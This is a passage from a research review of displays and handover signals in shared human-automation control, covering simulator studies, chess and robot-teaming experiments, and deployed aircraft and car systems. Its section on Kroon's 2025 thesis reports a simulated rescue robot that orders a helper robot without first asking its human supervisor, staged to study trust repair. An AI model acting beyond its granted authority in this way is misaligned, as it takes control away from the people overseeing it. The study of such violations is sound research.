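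The displays probably affected how much control players kept, but the direction is uncertain. Seeing the agent's plan could give players less reason to interfere when it was about to aim at a dangerous missile, and more reason when it was about to make a mistake, which this agent often did. Ideally, players would interfere more when the agent was wrong and less when it was right, but total control time doesn't measure that.

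The performance results for individual displays come from sessions in which players had a display but no agent. Priority numbers and missile paths each raised precision, the share of hits that were on dangerous missiles, by about five percentage points over playing without help. Showing the agent's plan lowered recall, the share of dangerous missiles that players hit, by nine points. Because players were aiming alone, these results don't establish which displays help a person and an agent share the aiming. The plan display was particularly odd in these sessions because it showed the intentions of an agent that wasn't moving the crosshair. Players scored higher with the agent present, whether or not they had a display.

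Neither self-rated workload nor self-rated awareness of the situation differed significantly between the displays. The agent itself lowered workload in every group. Daronnat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people did better with displays that describe the situation than with displays that tell them what to do, "even though this increased cognitive load". Their workload results don't support the claim that load increased. Elsewhere in the discussion they say that the prescriptive displays gave better support overall, so designers should be wary of choosing between the two types based on this experiment.

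### Lights and symbols in automated cars

Car researchers have come closer to testing control-state displays directly. They mostly use the standard levels of driving automation. At level 0, the driver does everything. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over.

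Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation can feel identical to the driver. In both, the car steers itself to stay in its lane, and the difference is who is responsible for watching. A driver can feel through the wheel how hard the automation is steering, but not whether it is all right to read a message. This is a gap in the horse-and-rider argument that is often easy to miss in the studies of aircraft and sticks. If a mode display is ever worth the attention it takes, it should be for telling these two levels apart.

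Muthumani and colleagues (2020) put up to 64 small lights around the rim of a simulator's steering wheel. The lights continuously showed the state of the automation and signalled when the system failed suddenly and the driver had to take over. Thirty-eight people compared two versions of the lights with a baseline without lights, then filled in questionnaires on user experience, trust and acceptance. The lights improved the user experience. The baseline makes this a proper comparison, but the study measured opinions. Drivers can like a display and still misread it, and they may look at the road less if they find it reassuring.

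The lights also combined two kinds of signal. A steady pattern that means "the car is driving" is a control-state display, while an alert that the driver must take over works like a control-granting indicator because it hands control to someone. If drivers respond better with both signals than with neither, either one could be the reason.

*Improving Driver Performance and Experience in Assisted and Automated Driving* (2022) also used steering-wheel lights that both showed the current mode and announced each change. It compared two designs, which differed in brightness, colour and pattern, with a baseline across manual, assisted and automated driving. This comparison can help a manufacturer choose a steering wheel, but separating the effects of the two signals would require one version with only steady lights and another with only announcements.

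*Enlightening mode awareness* (2023) tested ambient lights in a driving simulator at automation levels 0, 2 and 3, placing them on the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell. The lights were meant to show drivers how much the car was doing and whether they could turn to other activities, and to help them through changes of mode. The study found the steering-wheel lights useful for momentary information and those below the windscreen useful for permanent information, which is a reason to display the two separately.

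This division makes sense. The driver needs to know quickly that control is about to change, and has to put their hands back on the wheel anyway. The current mode can be shown at the edge of the driver's vision, where it demands little attention until the driver wants it. The attention a display demands therefore depends partly on where each signal goes, and putting both in one place may make each as demanding as the worse of the two. But usefulness is again a weaker outcome than correct knowledge. The finding suggests where to put the signals, but researchers would still need to test what drivers believe at a given moment.

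### Telling drivers the mode or how far to trust it

A display could show drivers who is in control, what they must do, or how reliable the automation is at that moment. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (2022) compared the last two kinds of display in an online simulation of automated driving. Some versions of each kind also helped people anticipate changes. Participants thought aloud during the simulated drives and described their experience and preferences afterwards.

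Advance information helped people understand upcoming changes, and the researchers saw no sign that it overloaded them or made them rely on the car too much. Information about reliability also did well, and the two together were the easiest to understand and use.

Neither kind of information simply labels who has control. A reliability display is closer to the horse that slows down when it is unsure of the path. In the lander game, it would be a gauge that falls as the agent approaches rough ground, which would help the player with the most important decision, when to step in. The label "Agent flying" would not help with that decision because it would be equally true over rough and smooth ground. This suggests that designers might do better to show how well the automation can cope than to repeat who is in charge, provided the automation can judge this. If it were confident but wrong, the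 gauge would rise when it should fall.

The study is better evidence of what people can understand than of what they will do, because participants watched a drive on a computer at home and talked about what they saw. They weren't steering and had no crash to avoid. Thinking aloud also kept their attention on the interface, so they may have noticed signals that a driver on a long, dull motorway would miss.

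Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, developed a design that surrounds the driver with continuous information about the mode. People understood it well and found it usable, with a fairly low task load. Tinga and colleagues recommend simulator and road tests next. The low task load is encouraging, since the attention a display takes can cancel its benefit. But drivers might also have known the mode without the display, so measuring how many mistakes it prevents would require a comparison with drivers who don't have it.

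All these designs treat control as a set of named modes. *Exploration of increasing drivers trust in a semi-autonomous vehicle* (2021) instead tried to show how much control the driver and the car each have. In its "tandem" concept, two shapes on the windscreen stand for the driver and the car. Shapes of equal size mean equal control, and a larger square means the car is doing most of the driving while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel. In its "tidal" concept, a calm wave stands for autonomous driving and a rough one for manual driving. The prototype also had grip sensors in the steering wheel and motors that made the wheel vibrate.

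Of these designs, this one comes closest to displaying α, the automation's share of authority, and it would suit horse-mode because a rider can loosen the reins gradually. It also has problems that a label avoids. Drivers may not be able to tell a 60% square from a 70% square at a glance, and it isn't obvious what they should do differently if they can. A wave that grows rough when the driver takes over could look like a warning about the road. The prototype combines the picture with touch signals, so comparing it with an ordinary dashboard wouldn't show whether the picture, the vibration or the grip sensing made the difference.

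### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tended to change how control works rather than how a display describes it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared manual, shared and traded steering. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) used a simulated telepresence robot, which a person steers from a distance, to compare shared control with switching between operator and robot control. In the switching mode, the operator's command replaced the robot's whenever the operator moved the joystick; otherwise the robot drove itself. An attentive operator would have learned little from a label showing who was in control, since that depended on whether they were moving the joystick.

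*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to varying what people see. In a cooperative cooking game, 116 people recruited online played with three versions of the same kind of AI partner. Its behaviour settings were hidden in one version, fixed in another, and adjustable by the player in the third. Players usually chose the partner with adjustable settings and judged it more predictable and more effective.

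The three versions separate what people know from what they can change, which designers often vary together. Comparing hidden settings with fixed ones that the player can see tests the value of information, and comparing fixed settings with adjustable ones tests the value of being able to act on it. Like the supervisors in Michigan, someone who learns that the agent is flying but can't do anything about it is in the position of a player who sees fixed settings. The strong preference for adjustable settings suggests that people care about being able to change a partner's behaviour, perhaps more than about a description of it. However, the settings governed how the partner behaved in the kitchen, not whose input prevailed, and a preference for a partner doesn't show that the pair performs better.

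*Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* has a display of control changes, but only the experimenter can see it. The text indicates a takeover without naming who now has control, and the same button switches control in both directions. An experimenter who knows which way the switch was set can work out who has control, but someone who missed the previous change could get it wrong. A control-state display should name the partner who now has control, even just after a change has been announced.

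### How large a test would have to be

The small samples in this field are a bigger problem for testing labels than for testing most other things, because mistakes about who is in control may be rare. In the invented figures for the lander game, a label reduces such mistakes from 12% of landings to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 0.05 threshold, an experiment needs about 180 landings with the label and 180 without, if the landings are independent. Landings by the same player are not independent, since some people are confused more often than others, so in practice it would need more. A dozen players with 15 landings each per condition would be about the minimum.

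With a stick that pushes back, the same example had the player wrong on only 4% of landings without a label and 3% with one. Detecting that difference takes about 5,300 landings in each condition. The better the stick works, the harder it is to show that a label adds anything. A small horse-mode experiment that found no effect would therefore leave open whether the label helps. It could still rule out a large benefit, which might be enough for a designer who knows how much attention the label takes.

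Researchers can make the test more sensitive by changing who has control when the change is easiest to miss. In horse-mode, the automation could take over or return control on a straight stretch, where the stick is still, while the player is busy with the memory task. If researchers paused the game a second or two later and asked who was flying, players would make many more mistakes that the label could prevent. The result would show whether the label can work at all, but it would exaggerate the label's benefit over a whole flight because it would cover only those difficult moments.

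Experiments on a control-granting indicator should also compare it with a neutral chime played at the same moments. An offer such as "agent ready to fly" may lead the player to hand over sooner because it gives information about the agent, or only because it interrupts the player and prompts a decision. If players handed over just as often after the chime, the words would have added nothing. The experiment would also have to include offers that the player ought to refuse, such as one just above the ground, where the agent usually crashes. Otherwise every acceptance would count as a success, and an indicator that pushed people into handing over too much would look like a good one.

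None of the experiments above tests the effect of a control-granting indicator separately from other changes, in horse-mode or any other form of shared control. An empty cell in the table means that none of their results is relevant to that outcome.

| Signal | Knowing who is in control | Timing of handover | Amount of handover | Team performance | Workload | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
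| Control-state display (lights or symbols for the driving mode) | People understood one design well, with no comparison against having no display | | | | Fairly low for the same design | Wheel lights that also signalled takeovers improved user experience |
| Advance notice of a change of mode | People better understood upcoming changes | | | | No sign of overload | |
| Control-granting indicator by itself | | | | | | |
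| Partner-input display (an operator's commands, seen or felt) | | | | | | Feeling the commands revealed the operator's aim better than seeing them, with no clear gain over hiding them |
| Threats, plans or performance in the missile game | | | Differed between displays, direction unclear | | No significant difference between displays | Some displays helped players who aimed without the agent |
| Interfaces meant to raise situation awareness in the lander game | | | | Inconclusive | | High and low scorers used the controls differently |

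## Experiments and interviews on when people hand control over or take it back

A person who knows who is in control must still decide whether to change it. Several experiments recorded these decisions without varying the display, though some varied how the agent behaved or what people knew about it. Their results suggest what else would influence a player when a label or an offer of control appeared on the screen.

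### Choosing half of a chess move

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners make each move together. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let players choose their role at the start of every turn, and an AI took the other role.

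A player in either role gives up part of the decision, and how much depends on the position. A brain who names the king when it has only one legal move has decided the whole move, while naming a queen with twenty legal moves leaves a lot to the hand. A player who switches roles therefore gives up one part of the choice and takes on another, rather than simply gaining or losing control.

Eight members of a chess club took part, rated from 400 (novice) to 2200 (advanced club player). Their partner was Maia, a program that imitates human play, including mistakes. It played at a fixed rating of 1500, but the players knew only that it was an AI. Each person practised on four positions and then played a full game against a computer opponent of about their own strength.

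The games produced over 400 choices of role. Nargund and colleagues excluded first moves and positions that one side had effectively won, leaving 381 choices. Players switched roles in 133 of these, or 35%, although the paper says they rarely changed roles. People who picked a role by tossing a coin would switch about half the time. The difference could be due to inertia, since it is tiring to weigh up two roles as well as the board, or to steady preferences. One player favoured the brain role to limit risk, and another took the hand role unless they had a particular move in mind.

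Before a switch, players looked around the board more widely. Gaze entropy, which is higher when a person's gaze is more spread out and less predictable, averaged 5.37 before a switch and 4.98 otherwise. The positions were also slightly more "fragile", meaning closer to a turning point in the game. They averaged 0.052 before a switch and 0.044 otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 1. These results fit the idea that people reconsider control when a decision is hard. However, the tests treated every choice as independent, although the choices came from only eight people. One player who always scans the whole board and often switches could account for much of the difference in gaze.

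Moves on turns with a switch were worse by about a tenth of a pawn, according to a strong chess engine. Switching may disrupt a player's thinking, but players also tended to switch in more fragile positions, where a good move may be harder to find.

In interviews after the game, players said they took the hand role when they had many options or didn't know what to do, so that the AI would narrow the choice. They took the brain role to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder. A difficult position could therefore lead players to take either role. An indicator that offered the AI more control whenever a position became difficult would suit a player who had run out of ideas but annoy one trying to save a queen.

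The players weren't good at predicting their own choices. Before the game, they said which role they would prefer with a weaker, similar or stronger partner, but only three of the eight then played that way. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much control they would hand to an AI.

### Predicting a switch

Nargund and colleagues also trained a model to predict, for each second a player spent thinking, whether the turn would end in a switch. They used seven of the games because one player's eye-tracking data were unreliable. With behavioural information such as gaze and facial expression, the model reached an F1 score of 0.65. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted switches that really happen, with recall, the share of real switches that the model predicts:

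F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.65, the model would catch 13 of every 20 switches and raise 7 false alarms in the process.

This is a modest result. Players switched on 128 of the 361 turns in these games, so always predicting a switch would give perfect recall, a precision of 0.35 and an F1 of about 0.52. This baseline may be too low, because the trained model made a prediction for every second, which gave long turns more weight. If half of those seconds belonged to turns that ended in a switch, always predicting a switch would give an F1 of 0.67.

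Adding information about the chess position raised the model's accuracy from 60.5% to 64.7% but lowered its F1 to 0.63. Always predicting "no switch" would be right on about 65% of turns. The test data came from other parts of the same seven games, so the model could do worse with a new player. Nargund and colleagues suggest using such signals to prompt people when they might want to change roles. At this accuracy, many of the prompts would interrupt people who did not want to change.

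### Knowing what the agent can do

Some of the chess players left unclear positions to Maia, and others took decisions back after moves they thought were bad. Trust was low overall. Players who won rated their trust in their partner at 3.5 out of 6 on average, and the others rated it at 1.8, but they answered after the game, so the result may have shaped their opinion.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of knowledge more directly in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*. They introduced 60 people to an agent in different ways before a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant flew one aircraft and the agent flew another. Together they had to identify targets and the targets' weapons. To identify the weapons, they had to fly closer and risk damage. In Auto mode, the agent set its own search priorities. In Priorities mode, the participant set them. In Override mode,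 the participant sent the agent to a particular point or told it to hold its position.

Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, twenty had a practice round with it, and twenty had neither. All three groups kept the agent in Priorities mode for more than 70% of the time. People who had practised used Auto mode more, especially in the first two of the four rounds. People who had read the description used Auto mode least and relied most on Override. Six participants who hadn't practised said they were reluctant to use Auto mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment in a round that counted.

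The practice round gave people both extra time with the agent and a safe chance to experiment, so it isn't clear which mattered. The effect also faded by the last two rounds, when the practice group was using Auto mode less and the groups' strategies had become more alike. A control display experiment that lasted only a few minutes might similarly measure how people behave with an unfamiliar agent.

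Knowledge had a clearer effect on which jobs people handed over. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's, and both groups that had learned about the agent gave it the dangerous job of identifying weapons more often than the third group did. Some people who had read the description left all the weapons to the agent, which didn't have time to identify every one alone, so the team missed the bonus for finishing early. Average scores were almost the same in the three groups, at 1,275 to 1,295 points.

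### Handing over when busy

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) set up a situation much like the lander game, where each partner does better in different places. People drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made its automatic navigation worse. In another, the driver had to compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes and say whether they were the same.

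Twenty-three people completed the course in three ways. They drove with a joystick, clicked on destinations for the robot to drive to, or switched freely between the two by pressing a button.

| | Joystick only | Robot drives | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time with 10 s added per collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |
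| Workload (lower is better) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

With the penalty for collisions included, people did significantly better when they could switch control than under either fixed arrangement. This is good evidence that trained people can choose well which partner should have control, because everyone tried all three arrangements and the researchers varied the order. But the choice was easier than usual, because each disturbance affected only one partner, the two disturbances never overlapped, and participants had already coped with both in training. The researchers had also told participants to prioritize the shapes over the driving, so those who handed over control when the shapes appeared were partly following instructions.

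Participants found switching more work and more stressful than letting the robot drive, but more fun. Many preferred it, like the NASA pilots who chose horse-mode over full automation despite the extra work.

Handing over the driving also seemed to free little attention. Participants took 33 seconds to complete a set of shapes when they had nothing else to do and 39 to 42 seconds during the drive, and the three arrangements did not differ significantly. Chiou and colleagues suggest that simply having the driving task waiting slowed people down. Similarly, a lander player who hands over a landing might get a better landing without doing much better on the memory task.

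### Requests that go unanswered

A busy person may need help but miss an offer of it. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) has some of the clearest figures on this, from an office game in which a person and a simulated robot sort deliveries. Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can fetch labels for them, so neither can finish alone. The person can command the robot at any time. Some versions of the robot can question a command once, but the command always prevails.

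Fifty people played, ten with each of five versions. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. The fifth, adaptive version used rules to change its level. For example, it acted on its own when it was confident about which label the person needed and asked when it wasn't.

| Autonomy | What the agent did when it ran out of work | Average score | Commands from the person | Response to the agent's messages |
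|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stopped | 206 | 30 | No messages |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 | 31 | 27% answered |
| Moderate | Suggested a job and waited | 203 | 19 | 66% accepted |
| High | Started another job and said so | 211 | 16 | 15% answered |
| Adaptive | Usually started another job | 220 | 17.5 | 42% accepted |

Teams had the highest average score with the adaptive agent, which the abstract presents as the best performance, but none of the differences in score was significant. The largest gap between two versions was 23 points, and scores within each version had a standard deviation of 31 to 37. The high-autonomy and adaptive versions led to significantly more accepted deliveries, because the agent could answer the doorbell when it rang behind the person.

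In three of the five versions, the published total of commands and answers together is smaller than the number of commands alone, which makes the command counts less reliable. It is still plausible that people gave many more commands to an agent that waited for instructions than to one that got on with the work.

People who played with the low-autonomy agent said they often missed its questions because they were concentrating on their own part of the task. Some were also reluctant to reply because answering meant moving a hand from the arrow keys to the mouse. A control-granting indicator in the lander game would have both problems. If accepting the agent's offer requires a click, a player steering with the keyboard may ignore a useful offer, and a researcher who counted only acceptances might conclude that the player didn't want help.

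Acceptance rates can also mislead when agents differ in what they ask about. People accepted 66% of the moderate agent's suggestions but only 42% of the adaptive agent's, though they rated the adaptive agent as more intelligent. This is probably because the adaptive agent did the obvious jobs without asking, while the moderate agent asked permission even to sort books. People readily agreed to such requests but found them unnecessary. An agent that asks only about doubtful cases is likely to be refused more often, and a lower acceptance rate can mean that it is choosing the right questions to ask.

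### The wish to keep control

People in the office game wanted the agent to take more initiative with its own work but disliked its suggestions about their own. When the agent suggested that they put books on a rack for it to sort, some felt interrupted even though this would have saved time. The 15% in the table refers to such messages, since the high-autonomy agent asked for a response only when it wanted the person to change what they were doing.

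People also differ widely in how much control they want. In the surveillance mission, some participants sent the agent no commands in four rounds. Seven others micromanaged it with so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round. Apart from these extremes, the amount of control people used had no significant effect on the team's score.

This variation makes it harder to measure a display's effect. Suppose a label leads every lander player to hand over two more landings out of twenty. If some players normally hand over none and others nearly all, a comparison of two small groups could easily miss the change, or show a difference only because one group had more micromanagers. Having each player fly both with and without the label would largely avoid this problem.

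### When both partners can take control

In Chiou and colleagues' experiment, only the person could switch who was driving. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* tested two controllers that could also make the switch, with 13 people who each drove a simulated robot through a disaster site. The older controller compared the robot's progress with what a route planner would achieve and switched who was driving when the gap became large. The newer one also estimated where the operator was trying to go and used a webcam to estimate whether they were looking at the screen. If the operator seemed to be exploring a place of interest, it left them in control.

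| Average per run | Older controller | Newer controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches by the AI | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

With the older controller, control switched between the operator and the AI about every ten seconds. The newer one roughly halved the conflicts, and ten of the 13 operators finished without a collision, compared with five using the older one. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for collisions and calls the difference significant. The 0.23 is probably a misprint for 0.023, which the published test statistic implies. Time and workload didn't differ significantly.

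The screen showed the current control mode throughout, as it had in the 2016 experiment. Operators may sometimes have missed it, but confusion about who was driving doesn't seem to have been the main cause of these conflicts. As in the earlier example of the side room, the conflicts were over who should be in control, which showing the current mode can't resolve. Giving the software better information about the person reduced them, but most control displays only inform the person about the machine.

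### After an agent oversteps

A machine that takes control without permission might also make people less willing to give it control later. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looked at how an agent could repair the damage. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue team with two robots. One robot explored and made plans, and was supposed to ask the person before using the other as a helper. About four minutes into the mission, it ordered the helper to assist without asking the person.

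The robot then promised all participants that it would do better. For half of them, it also lowered its own autonomy. It began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the person stop it from working with the helper.

Lowering the robot's autonomy didn't restore trust. After the robot made amends, average trust fell by another 1.4 points in the group that received only the promise and by 5.9 points in the group that also received more authority. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Given the published spread, the data are compatible with the extra authority having any effect from lowering trust by about 13 points to raising it by 4.

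Nine of the 15 people who had the new button used it to cut the robot off from the helper. By the end, five of the nine had restored the robot's access and four had not. The button presses are better evidence about handover than the trust scores because they record what people did with their authority. They don't show that the violation caused people to withdraw control, since everyone with the button had experienced the violation. Some people may have pressed the button because it was new or because they needed the helper themselves.

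The violation may have been too mild. One participant thought the robots had done exactly what they were told. A participant who received only the promise felt that control could disappear at any time because the robot might stop asking questions or go silent. In this game, silence often meant that the robot was waiting for an answer to a message the person had missed. A "waiting for you" indicator could have prevented this worry, whatever its effect on trust in general.

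Kroon suggests that extra work limited how much trust the group with more authority recovered. But in that group, people who reported a higher workload tended to recover more trust, and the two groups' workloads didn't differ significantly. The participants came from Kroon's own social network. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to over a second by the end, so trust may have fallen partly because the robots seemed slow.

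### An AI that recommends a takeover

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight simulator with something close to a control-granting indicator. The participant flies a fighter on a mission with several strikes, a refuelling stop and no-fly zones. In the dynamic condition, an AI recommends that it take over altitude and heading, and the participant can accept or reject this. In the manual condition, the participant can turn on a simplified autopilot but gets no recommendation. In the reference condition, the participant has no assistance.

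These are pilot data, published to show what the simulator can measure:

| Average | No assistance | Autopilot on request | AI recommends a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Self-rated alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The averages favour the recommendations but don't isolate their effect. The AI in the dynamic condition could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so participants may have done better because they had a better autopilot. Practice may also explain the difference, since the mission was the same each time. The protocol lists no assistance, autopilot and recommendations in that order, followed by the same three again. If participants flew them in this order, they had the most practice within each round when they reached the recommendations.

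A test of the recommendation itself would give every participant the same autopilot and have the AI suggest using it in only some flights. Paul and colleagues propose recording transition warnings and the percentage of takeovers in later work, which would help show whether people accept more help or just get better help. Their wider design would let the AI take control without asking when a person has too little time to decide. Kroon's participants briefly lost authority over a helper robot, and losing control of a fighter could provoke a much stronger reaction.

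### Comparing the reasons

The evidence is strongest for workload. In an experiment that tested each person under both conditions, people did better when they could hand over driving while busy than when they couldn't. The evidence for perceived ability is next strongest, because Bowers and colleagues varied what people learned about the agent and found that their choices of mode differed. The evidence on difficulty is weaker, because the chess players faced whatever positions arose in their games. The wish for control appears repeatedly in what people say and in the differences between them, but none of these experiments manipulated it. The evidence for earlier violations is weakest, because Kroon had no group in which the robot behaved properly throughout.

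These reasons can conflict. Suppose the lander player is doing the memory task when the agent offers to fly a landing on rough ground. Being busy is a reason to accept, but the player may hesitate because the agent crashed on rough ground two landings ago. A player who dislikes giving up control may refuse regardless, and one who is absorbed in the memory task may not see the offer. The player's response is therefore weak evidence of how the offer's wording affects acceptance, unless the experiment holds these other factors constant.

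A label reading "agent flying" does not directly address any of these reasons. It could still matter if players were wrong about who was flying. But the chess players chose their role every turn and the robot operators had the mode on their screens, and both groups still kept changing their minds about control. An offer is more likely to influence handover, because it can arrive when the player is busy and can include a reason to expect the agent to do well. The surveillance mission suggests that letting people try the agent safely might increase their willingness to let it decide more than a written reason would.

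### Small samples and low stakes

Small samples limit what these experiments can rule out. Even if none of eight chess players behaves in a certain way, up to 31% of similar players could still do so. The 4.5-point difference between Kroon's two groups was smaller than the ordinary variation among people in the same group.

The participants were also unusual. Most of those in the surveillance mission played video games more than five hours a week or had in the past, and those who tested the 2022 controllers came from a university pool. The researchers who ran those tests note that real operators are usually experts or have had extensive training. Experts might hand over control less often because they drive better, or more often because they know when the software is reliable.

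Mistakes can also matter less in a game than in real work. In the office game, a wrong label delayed people by a few seconds, and most worked around it by preparing a different document. This kept scores close together and made it reasonable to let the agent guess. A wrong drug label in a hospital would be more serious, and people there might insist on approving every label, even if the agent were just as accurate.

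Timing is the hardest thing to carry over from chess to steering, because a chess position doesn't change while a player decides which role to take, but a lander keeps falling. An offer worth accepting at 200 metres may be dangerous at 20.

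## Control displays and handovers in deployed aircraft, cars and software agents

Airline pilots hand over control in flight through a spoken exchange. In the version that American flight instructors teach, the pilot giving up the controls says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, so someone is still flying the aircraft if the offer goes unanswered.

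The spoken exchange is a control-granting indicator, but it leaves no lasting display of who has control. A pilot who was distracted during the exchange has nothing to check afterward, and people under stress may skip the words.

### What Airbus sidesticks show

On Airbus airliners with sidesticks, the two pilots' sticks move independently. Each pilot can hardly see the other's stick movements and feels no force from them, so the aircraft warns both pilots by voice and light when both sticks are in use. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gives the background in *Dual inputs an underestimated phenomenon on aeroplanes with conventional flight controls*.

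Only one pilot should fly at a time. If both move their sticks, the aircraft adds the two commands together and limits the total to one stick's full deflection, according to FlyByWire's *Lateral Console*, a manual for a flight simulator. With p and q for the two deflections, each between −1 and 1:

command = p + q, limited to the range −1 to 1

If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled halfway back. If both pull halfway back, it responds as if one had pulled fully back, which is twice what either pilot asked for. In the weighted input blending described earlier, by contrast, two partners who make the same input get exactly that input.

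A pilot can press a button on the stick to take priority and cancel the other pilot's commands. The table combines descriptions from two simulator projects, FlyByWire and A320Sim (*Sidestick Priority*).

| Event | Signal | What the pilots learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots move their sticks | Green lights flash on both sides, and a voice says "dual input" | Both are commanding, but not what each is commanding |
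| One pilot takes priority | A red arrow lights up in front of the other, and a voice names the side with priority | Who has authority |
| The pilot without priority keeps moving the stick | A green light comes on in front of the pilot with priority | The other pilot is still trying to steer |
| A pilot pushes hard on the stick while the autopilot is flying | The autopilot disconnects, and an alert comes on | The automation has stopped flying |

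The red arrow is a control-state display placed in front of the pilot most likely to be wrong about who has control. The single green light is a very crude partner-input display, since it shows that the other pilot is commanding something but not in which direction.

A post on a pilots' forum, *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?*, reproduces what appears to be Airbus's account of these signals. They were mainly meant to prevent long periods of dual input, and pilots from Airbus, airlines, unions and regulators helped test them. Many dual inputs are harmless. The BEA cites a 2006 Airbus analysis that includes "spurious" inputs, which are short and small, and "comfort" inputs, in which a pilot briefly adjusts the flight path. Comfort inputs can matter if they surprise the pilot who is flying.

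### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the flight path, according to the investigators' account quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

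The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) records that when the autopilot disconnected, the right-seat copilot immediately said he had the controls. About a minute and a half later, the left-seat copilot took priority, and the right-seat copilot took it back almost at once without saying so. Late in the descent, both moved their sticks at the same time. The BEA notes that one pilot can't easily observe the other's sidestick inputs, and that flying at night in cloud makes the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor.

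At the first handover, the crew knew that the automation had stopped flying and which of them had taken over, but they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. At the second, the spoken exchange broke down. The priority signals could show the copilot on the left who had authority, but not that his colleague was mostly pulling the nose up. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, treats information about who has control and what they are doing as separate needs. Its 2003 human factors design standard says automated systems should keep users informed of both their operating mode and their intent.

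Linked sticks might have saved the aircraft, because the copilot on the left would have felt the pull, but we can't be sure without a comparable flight that had the same crew, the same failure and linked sticks. He might have felt the pull and thought it was correct, as his colleague apparently did. The BEA also found that dual inputs are an underestimated problem on aircraft with conventional controls, so linking the controls doesn't remove conflict.

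The case also involves two people rather than a person and an AI partner. A copilot can ask a colleague with the same training what he is doing and expect an answer, but a pilot working with automation depends on the signals its designers provided.

### Lights on the wheel and findings about drivers

Some production cars have the kind of steering-wheel light that researchers have tested in simulators. General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free level 2 system, has a light bar on the rim. Solid green means the car is steering, and blue means the driver is steering while the system waits to resume. Flashing green means the driver should look at the road, and flashing red means the driver should take over.

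Without the blue light, a driver who nudges the wheel might not know whether they have adjusted the automation or switched it off. The solid green light doesn't indicate that drivers must keep watching the road, so the system also uses a camera to check where they are looking.

US accident investigators have found that a car can fail to keep its driver engaged even without signs of confusion about who is steering. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, also a level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2017 that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also judged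 that sensing force on the steering wheel was not an effective way to ensure drivers stayed engaged.

A more prominent "Autopilot on" label might have made no difference to this driver, and could even have reassured him. A camera that detected he wasn't looking might have helped. Investigators can reconstruct what the car displayed and recorded, but they can't test whether a different display would have prevented the crash.

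In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration raised concerns that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that included more prominent visual alerts. In April 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after crashes of cars that had received it. Those crashes don't show how many others the update prevented, or what effect the alerts had on their own, because the update made other changes too.

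UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 in the countries that apply it, specifies some of the displays for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. An active system must show a symbol of a steering wheel or vehicle with "A" or "AUTO", or an equivalent standard symbol, and give a signal that drivers can notice at the edge of their vision, for example on the rim of the wheel. To request a takeover, the car must show hands and a steering wheel, add a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

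The regulation requires a control-state display and a separate control-granting indicator. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers level 2 assistance and puts more weight on monitoring whether the driver is engaged, which seems the right emphasis after the Williston crash. Legal requirements are evidence of what regulators think drivers need, but they don't measure what drivers understand.

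### Permission for an action

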